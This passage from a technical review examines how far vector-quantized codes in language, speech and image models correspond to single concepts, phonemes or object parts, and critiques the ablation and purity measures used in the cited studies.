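In another test, four language models rated how well the words or sentences behind a code supported the model's prediction, on a scale of 1 (poor), 2 (fair) and 3 (good). CLVQ-VAE averaged 1.89, the single-layer VQ-VAE 1.82, the sparse autoencoder 1.80 and clustering 1.68. These differences are small, and the best average is slightly below "fair". Their ratings agreed well for the toxic comments but hardly at all for the news stories. Garg and colleagues also report a win rate of 66.7%, but this compares the methods' average ratings in each setting, not their ratings on individual texts.

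The human study gave a clearer result. Fourteen people looked at word clouds for 19 film reviews, without seeing the reviews, and guessed whether the model had classified each review as positive or negative. Their guesses matched the model's prediction 78% of the time with word clouds from CLVQ-VAE and 54% of the time with word clouds from clustering. Chance is 50%. They were also more confident with CLVQ-VAE (8.4 out of 10, compared with 6.0 for clustering).

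The difference amounts to four or five reviews out of only 19. The 14 readers mostly agreed with each other about each word cloud, so they add less evidence than 14 independent readers would. The task also requires only that a code reveal the sentiment, so a code for any kind of praise would do very well.

Some of the word clouds did reveal more than the label. One review praised an actor's "decent imitation of Brando's godfather", but the model classified it as negative. The winning code's words included "fake", "parody", "imitation" and "ripped". This fairly specific theme suggests why the model made the mistake, since reviewers more often use such words to complain that a film is unoriginal.

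### More codes, less even use

Garg and colleagues trained codebooks of five sizes on RoBERTa's activations for film reviews. Perplexity is again the effective number of codes in use.

| Codes | Perplexity | Perplexity as a share of all codes | Accuracy after removing the selected code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 60% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 6.7% |
| 400 | 139 | 35% | 6.1% |
| 800 | 168 | 21% | 12.1% |
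| 1,200 | 185 | 15% | 10.0% |

A codebook of 50 codes must cover everything in the reviews, so many unrelated words have to share a code. Larger codebooks reduce this sharing at first, but as they keep growing, the added codes go largely unused. Tripling the number of codes from 400 to 1,200 raised the effective number only from 139 to 185. Garg and colleagues chose 400 as a compromise. They did not measure how interpretable the codes were at each size, so their claim that small codebooks are harder to interpret is reasonable but untested.

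The last column hardly changes between 50 and 400 codes. Each code in the smallest codebook must cover far more material, yet removing one had nearly the same effect as removing one from a larger codebook. The ablation test therefore seems unable to detect the kind of sharing that matters most for whether a code has a single meaning.

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* found a similar pattern on news stories, where the effect of removing a code was almost constant with 200, 400 and 800 codes. Its method, VQLC, restarts unused codes, and 397 to 399 of its 400 codes were assigned tokens. Restarts can keep a codebook of this size in use, but they don't make the codes any purer.

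### VQLC and ordinary clustering

VQLC tests the single-winner idea more strictly than CLVQ-VAE, because its decoder has to rebuild each last-layer activation from one code, without access to the original vector or to neighbouring codes. After training, VQLC represents each concept by the average of the encoded activations assigned to a code, together with the tokens they came from.

The study compared VQLC with k-means and hierarchical clustering on the same three tasks. It removed a concept's direction from the vector the model uses for its decision and measured how much the model's confidence in its prediction changed, instead of training a probe. The table averages the published results over the three tasks.

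| Model | VQLC | K-means | Hierarchical clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| BERT | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Llama | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

VQLC had the largest effect in 7 of the 12 settings, but most of the differences are tiny. Its clearest advantage is on Llama, where all the effects are small. The k-means baseline may also be at a disadvantage because it forms clusters by distance but assigns new tokens by cosine similarity, which can pick a different cluster.

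The methods differ much more in the time and memory they need. Hierarchical clustering compares every pair of tokens, so both grow with the square of the number of tokens. It took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed beyond that. For 500,000 tokens, VQLC took about nine minutes and k-means about seven. VQLC needed 2.5 GB of memory and k-means 17.5 GB, because VQLC processes the data in small batches. K-means can also run in small batches, so saving this memory doesn't require a VQ-VAE.

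Three language models also ranked the concepts from each method, and VQLC had the best average rank in 8 of 12 settings. The models were instructed not to reward general overlap with the topic when another explanation was more specific, so their rankings are better evidence of narrow meaning than the ablation test. However, they saw at most ten words or five sentences per concept.

Some codes look narrower than the task's labels. In the news stories, one code covers baseball players such as Jeter and Ramirez, and another covers football clubs such as Arsenal and Everton. Others cover words about clinical trials and cancer, or about Wi-Fi and internet telephony. These are chosen examples, so they can't show how common such codes are.

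### VQLC and sparse autoencoders

To compare its codes with sparse autoencoders, *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* turned each autoencoder into a kind of codebook by assigning every token to its most active latent and averaging the activations of each latent's tokens. It then removed the direction of that average. In a separate test, it switched off the most active latents directly. The table gives the change in confidence for two newer models, Qwen3.5-2B and Gemma-3-4B.

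| Model and texts | VQLC code | Average for top latent | Top latent switched off | Top five switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, news | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen, comments | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| Qwen, film reviews | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Gemma, news | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Gemma, comments | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Gemma, film reviews | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

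The codes beat the averages in all six rows. But assigning each token to one latent discards that latent's strength and all the other latents, and the autoencoder needs both to describe an activation. In two of the six rows, switching off five latents together had a larger effect than removing a code.

VQLC also trained its codes on texts from the task, while the autoencoders were taken ready-made from general collections of features. When all the texts are film reviews, much of the capacity of 400 codes can go to sentiment. On Qwen, the top-latent method produced 601 to 1,834 groups, depending on the task, and fewer of them appeared in the test texts. The study counts frequent activation in favour of VQLC, but a code for something rare should be inactive most of the time.

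### Why ablation favours broad codes

A change in confidence measures only a code's effect on the task's label. A code that consistently stood for the names of months and nothing else would still score close to zero on film reviews. A single code for sport could score as well as separate codes for baseball players and football clubs, since removing any of these codes might make the model less sure that a story is about sport. The test therefore doesn't measure whether a codebook separates players from clubs.

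It also favors codes that remove more of the activation. If the cosine similarity between an activation and a code is s, removing the code's direction leaves √(1 − s²) of the activation's length. That is 31% at a similarity of 0.95 and 95% at a similarity of 0.3. The average of a group of similar activations will usually have a high similarity to each of them, because it includes everything they have in common. A latent that represents one feature will usually have a much lower similarity. Removing the average takes out sentiment along with topic, grammar and whatever else the group shares, and losing any of these can lower the model's confidence.

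At the extreme, the measure would favour a codebook with a separate code for every activation. Removing an activation's own direction leaves a vector of zeros and so destroys all its information, but such a codebook would explain nothing. A fairer comparison would remove the same amount from each activation and also check that unrelated properties survive. For example, removing a code that is supposed to mean "negative review" should make the model lose the sentiment but still be able to tell whether the review is about a comedy or a thriller.

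## Observational studies: what the codes of speech and image models stand for

Many systems that compress or generate speech and images also contain codebooks. Engineers usually train these codebooks to help a decoder rebuild the original or to give a second network something easier to generate, not to make the codes readable. Tamkin and colleagues measured the precision of language-model codes that already looked meaningful, but in speech and images researchers can count what every code in use coincides with. Speech also has ready-made labels in phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words, such as the first sounds of "sip" and "zip".

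### Matching codes to phonemes

In the paper that introduced the VQ-VAE, van den Oord and colleagues trained a model on raw speech recordings, without transcripts. The model had 128 codes and represented each second of audio with a sequence of 25 codes. They matched each code to whichever of 41 phonemes it most often coincided with, then used these matches to guess the phoneme at each moment. The guesses were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for always guessing the most common phoneme.

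The codebook had three times as many codes as there are phonemes, so a shortage of codes can't fully explain the errors. Van den Oord and colleagues note that a code's meaning could depend on the codes before it. If so, a mapping that used sequences of codes would be more accurate, and a list with one meaning per code would be incomplete.

They also encoded one person's speech and decoded it with another speaker's identity, which produced the same words in the second person's voice. This suggests that the codes leave out much of what is specific to a voice, although the evidence is a set of audio samples, with no measurement of how much speaker information remains in the codes. The codes didn't have to carry the speaker's identity, because the decoder received it separately. The decoder also predicted each moment of sound from the sound before it. As Dieleman, Nash and colleagues (2021) point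 out in *Variable-rate discrete representation learning*, such a decoder can supply local detail by itself, leaving the codes free to represent larger-scale structure.

### Larger codebooks split more and still mix

Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, measured merging and splitting in four Indian languages. They used k-means to group the activations of a pretrained speech model into 500 to 10,000 clusters, which they call units. A separate network then turned the units back into speech. The table gives their results for Bengali.

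| Units | Purity | Phoneme's share in one unit | Uncertainty removed | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 46% |
| 2,000 | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 35% |
| 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.46 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.51 | 25% |

Purity here is the share of short sound frames that belong to the most common phoneme of their unit. The next column measures how far the frames of one phoneme stay together in a single unit. The fourth gives phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), the share of the uncertainty about the phoneme that disappears once the unit is known:

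PNMI = I(unit; phoneme) / H(phoneme)

The last column shows how many words a speech recogniser got wrong in the rebuilt speech. It got 13% wrong in the original recordings.

With 500 units, some units merged sounds. In Telugu, /l/ and /s/ shared their most common unit, as did short and long "a" in Bengali and Hindi. Using 10,000 units reduced the mixing, and these sounds then had separate most common units. But almost half of the Bengali frames were still in a unit dominated by another phoneme, and each phoneme was scattered over far more units than before.

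The extra units mostly don't seem to separate individual voices. When Kothari and colleagues rebuilt speech from units alone, its similarity to the original speaker stayed between 0.16 and 0.21 however many units they used, compared with 0.63 to 0.72 for different recordings of the same person. The voice often changed in the middle of an utterance, sometimes from male to female. They didn't test the effect of changing a single unit.

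Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025) report a similar pattern for English in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*. Most units favoured particular phonemes, related vowels tended to share units, and increasing the number of units from 125 to 250 made the divisions finer. Their evidence for this is plots, with no purity score or chance level.

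### One phoneme, different codes in different places

Mimi, a speech codec used with language models, has eight residual codebooks and selects one code from each codebook every 80 milliseconds. In *Probing the phon\*, representations of the Mimi codebooks*, Saloev, Ballier and Pacquetet (2026) studied recordings of two English sentences, one read by 58 people and the other by 55. They labelled each code with the phoneme that took up most of its 80 milliseconds.

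In the first codebook, a code's most common phoneme accounted for about 89% of its uses on average. PNMI was 0.84 for both sentences, compared with 0.22 and 0.29 when the codes were shuffled. But a phoneme's most common code covered only 39% of its appearances, and the effective number of codes per phoneme was about six.

Those codes also changed with the sentence. For 14 of the 15 phonemes that occurred in both sentences, the codes differed more than chance would explain. For some, including /s/ and /g/, the two sentences shared almost no codes. Such a code means something closer to "s in this setting" than "s". This is plausible because phonemes sound different in different positions. For example, the "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air that the "p" in "spin" lacks. *Leveraging Allophony in Self-Supervised Speech Models for Atypical Pronunciation Assessment* (2025) finds that these variants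 of a phoneme, called allophones, form separate clusters in the activations of speech models. Mimi's time step is also about as long as an average phoneme in these recordings, so many codes cover parts of two sounds.

The 89% probably overstates how well a code identifies a phoneme in general. Everyone read the same two sentences, so a code that appeared only at one point in a sentence would score as well as one that appeared wherever a particular phoneme occurred. Saloev and colleagues calculated purity separately for each sentence and don't report whether a code matched the same phoneme in both.

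They also found PNMI of 0.56 to 0.67 in the other seven codebooks and concluded that phonetic information is spread across all eight. This conclusion is harder to judge because they give no shuffled baseline for those codebooks. The first sentence provides only 2,436 code selections (58 speakers times 42 time steps). If these were assigned at random to 500 codes, with 20 equally common phonemes, PNMI would be about 0.5, because rarely used codes inflate it just as they inflate label purity.

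Mimi's first codebook was also shaped by more than compression, because its developers trained it to imitate WavLM, a model that learns from large amounts of speech. EnCodec, a codec trained to reconstruct sound, scored only 0.28 on a larger set of recordings from the same collection. The data differ, but the gap suggests that much of the match with phonemes comes from the imitation.

Saloev and colleagues ran a causal test on eight sentences from one speaker. A speech recogniser got 49% of words wrong after Mimi had compressed and rebuilt the recordings. Replacing one code in the first codebook left the error rate unchanged, while replacing every code from that codebook with the same code raised it to 70%. The first codebook as a whole therefore matters for understanding the words, but the test doesn't show what any particular code does. To find out, they could replace a code for /s/ with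 one for /t/ and check whether listeners hear a "t".

### Does the residue hold the noise?

The quantization residue is the encoder's output minus the selected code. Gopal, Anshul and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Disentanglement on Discrete Speech Representations for Noise-Robust ASR*, propose that the codes can keep the content of speech while the residue holds background noise. They placed a codebook between the frozen encoder and decoder of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. A small classifier identified the type of noise from the residue with 98.2% accuracy on validation recordings, whose ten noise types also appeared in the training data.

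The training was designed to produce this split. One part of the loss rewards residues that reveal the noise type, and another pulls the codes for noisy speech towards the encoder's output for a clean recording of the same words. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary codebook would separate speech from noise. The codes may also still carry noise that is recognisable in the residue, and a second classifier, trained on the codes, is needed to test that. Gopal and colleagues instead compared the representations of clean and noisy versions of the same speech, which were mostly close but differed in silences and in some hissing consonants.

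The gain in speech recognition is also weaker evidence than it looks. On noisy recordings, the system got 2.5% of words wrong, against 13.7% for unmodified Whisper. But Whisper got 12.8% wrong on clean versions of the same recordings, so noise explains only about one percentage point of its errors. Most of the improvement must come from adapting to this dataset. The fairer baseline, extra layers without a codebook, had an error rate of 3.8%. In a smaller version of the system, adding only the noise classifier to training lowered the error rate from 3.9% to 3.6%.

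### Image codes as visual words

Most image codebooks select one code for each square of a grid. Researchers call these selections visual tokens and often compare them to words. In *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, Chan, Corona and colleagues (2024) tested this comparison on five image codebooks, using photographs labeled for whole objects, their parts and the parts of those parts. The table gives the range across the five codebooks.

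| Labels | Purity | Label's share in one code | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole objects | 2.3–4.4% | 0.1–0.7% | 0.9–13.7% |
| Parts | 4.2–7.0% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.1–4.5% |
| Sub-parts | 1.5–3.7% | 0.1–0.6% | 0.4–13.3% |

Chan and colleagues conclude that visual tokens mostly represent parts of objects, because purity is highest for parts. This is weak evidence, because they give no chance level for purity, which depends on how many labels there are and how common each one is. On the last measure, which accounts for how uncertain the label was to begin with, parts ranked lowest for all five codebooks.

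All the scores are low, which is partly unavoidable with this method. The labels record which objects an image contains, but not which squares each object covers, so a code for a patch of sky counts towards "dog" whenever the picture contains a dog. The codes were also used much more evenly than words are, and almost all of them appeared within the first 100 images.

Other tests suggest that a grid code stands for something less than an object part. *Improving Autoregressive Visual Generation with Cluster-Oriented Token Prediction* (2025) replaced the codes of an image with similar ones from the codebook of VQGAN, a widely used image model, and the decoded picture hardly changed. This causal test shows that many of the codes are near-synonyms. *SemHiTok* (2025) found that grouping image patches by their VQGAN code reduced the variation in their pixels by only 9.5%. VQGAN rebuilds images well,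 so the look of a patch probably depends heavily on the neighbouring codes too.

### Concepts as combinations of codes

If single codes carry so little, a concept such as "goldfinch" might correspond to a combination of codes. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) looked for such combinations in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*. They generated images of 1,000 kinds of object with VQGAN, which represents each image as a grid of 256 codes. They then trained a classifier to identify the object from the codes and used its gradients to find the 20 most influential codes in each image. For each kind of object, they kept the 100 codes that appeared most often among those 20.

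To test the selection, they covered the patches that had these codes in new images and ran ordinary image classifiers on the results. As a baseline, they did the same with the 100 most common codes for the same kind of object.

| | Selected codes | Most common codes |
|---|---|---|
| Patches covered, out of 256 | 42 | 64 |
| Fall in accuracy, ResNet50 | 46.6 points | 41.9 points |
| Fall in accuracy, ViT-B/16 | 9.5 points | 7.3 points |

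Covering the selected codes' patches impaired classification more, with a third fewer patches covered, so these codes do tend to fall on the parts that identify an object. In some examples, the same code falls on the red crown of a black grouse, or on the flame of a candle, in several pictures. But covering a patch removes its pixels whatever its code, so the test shows that the patch matters to a classifier without showing that the code has the same meaning elsewhere.

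In a second test, Yang and colleagues changed the codes themselves. For 500 images of ten kinds of bird, they searched for 16 codes, in a fixed block of the grid, that would make their classifier identify a different kind of bird. They checked the decoded images with other classifiers. For ResNet18, the average probability of the new bird rose from 0.02 to 0.18, while that of the original fell from 0.80 to 0.51. A method that adjusted the vectors first and then rounded them to the nearest codes had a smaller effect. So a combination of codes can shift an image towards another concept, though the original bird usually remained more likely. The researchers didn't measure the effect of any of the 16 codes separately.

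They also used codes to look for bias in DALL-E mini, which generates images from text. They selected ten codes typical of images of white doctors and ten typical of images of black doctors, then generated 2,000 images from a prompt that mentioned only "a doctor". Codes from the first group appeared 8.6 times per image and codes from the second 2.3 times. This ratio of nearly four falls to about two when the codes are selected from the top five in each training image instead of the top 20. The counts also don't show where in the image the codes appear, so a code associated with pale skin could be appearing on a wall or a white coat.

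### When one selection changes the whole picture

Changing a single code can have a recognisable effect if the code isn't tied to one square of the image. TiTok describes a whole image with 32 codes in a fixed order, chosen from a codebook of 4,096. In *Highly Compressed Tokenizer Can Generate Without Training*, Lao Beyer, Li and colleagues (2025) copied one of these codes from a reference image into the same position in another. Depending on the position, this changed the background blur, the lighting or the sharpness, and it worked on almost any image. Transferring an animal's pose worked only sometimes. The evidence is visual examples, but the edits intervene directly on single codes.

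A code's meaning here also depends on its position. The same code could set the lighting in one position and the blur in another, so a dictionary for TiTok might need up to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries. *One-D-Piece* (2025) describes a similar system in which replacing the first code changes the background. However, *Composable Visual Tokenizers with Generator-Free Diagnostics of Learnability* (2026) warns that the codes in these systems can be highly entangled, so they may not have such distinct roles. It trains its decoder on codes swapped between images to prevent this.

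As with Mimi, the training objective affects how well image codes match human categories. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models*, trained two versions of an image codebook, one with an extra loss that ties images to text. They measured how much more often each code and each caption word occurred together than chance would predict. The extra loss strengthened this association for the names of objects, and a language model trained on the resulting codes answered more questions about images correctly (61% against 57%). But the rebuilt images were slightly worse.

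### What a match with labels can show

A match between codes and labels is a correlation. A code that coincides with /s/ might represent the phoneme, or only the hiss that usually comes with it, and the decoder might treat the two differently. Distinguishing these possibilities requires changing the code, and none of the speech studies replaced the code for one sound with the code for another to see whether the word changed.

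People also choose the labels, so purity measures how closely the codes follow those labels, not whether each code has one meaning. The same was true of the sentiment labels for film reviews. Mimi's six codes per phoneme would look less like splitting if the labels distinguished allophones.

Speech is also easy to describe with a single code at a time, because a person pronounces roughly one phoneme at a time. Phonemes therefore exclude each other, much like the states of the machine in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment. Other features, such as the voice, can reach the decoder by another route or go into further codebooks. A square of an image is harder to describe with one code because it has a colour, a texture and perhaps an edge, though it is only a small piece of the scene. A language model's hidden state usually has to represent more features at once than either, so a single code could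 fail to describe it even if every speech code stood for exactly one phoneme.
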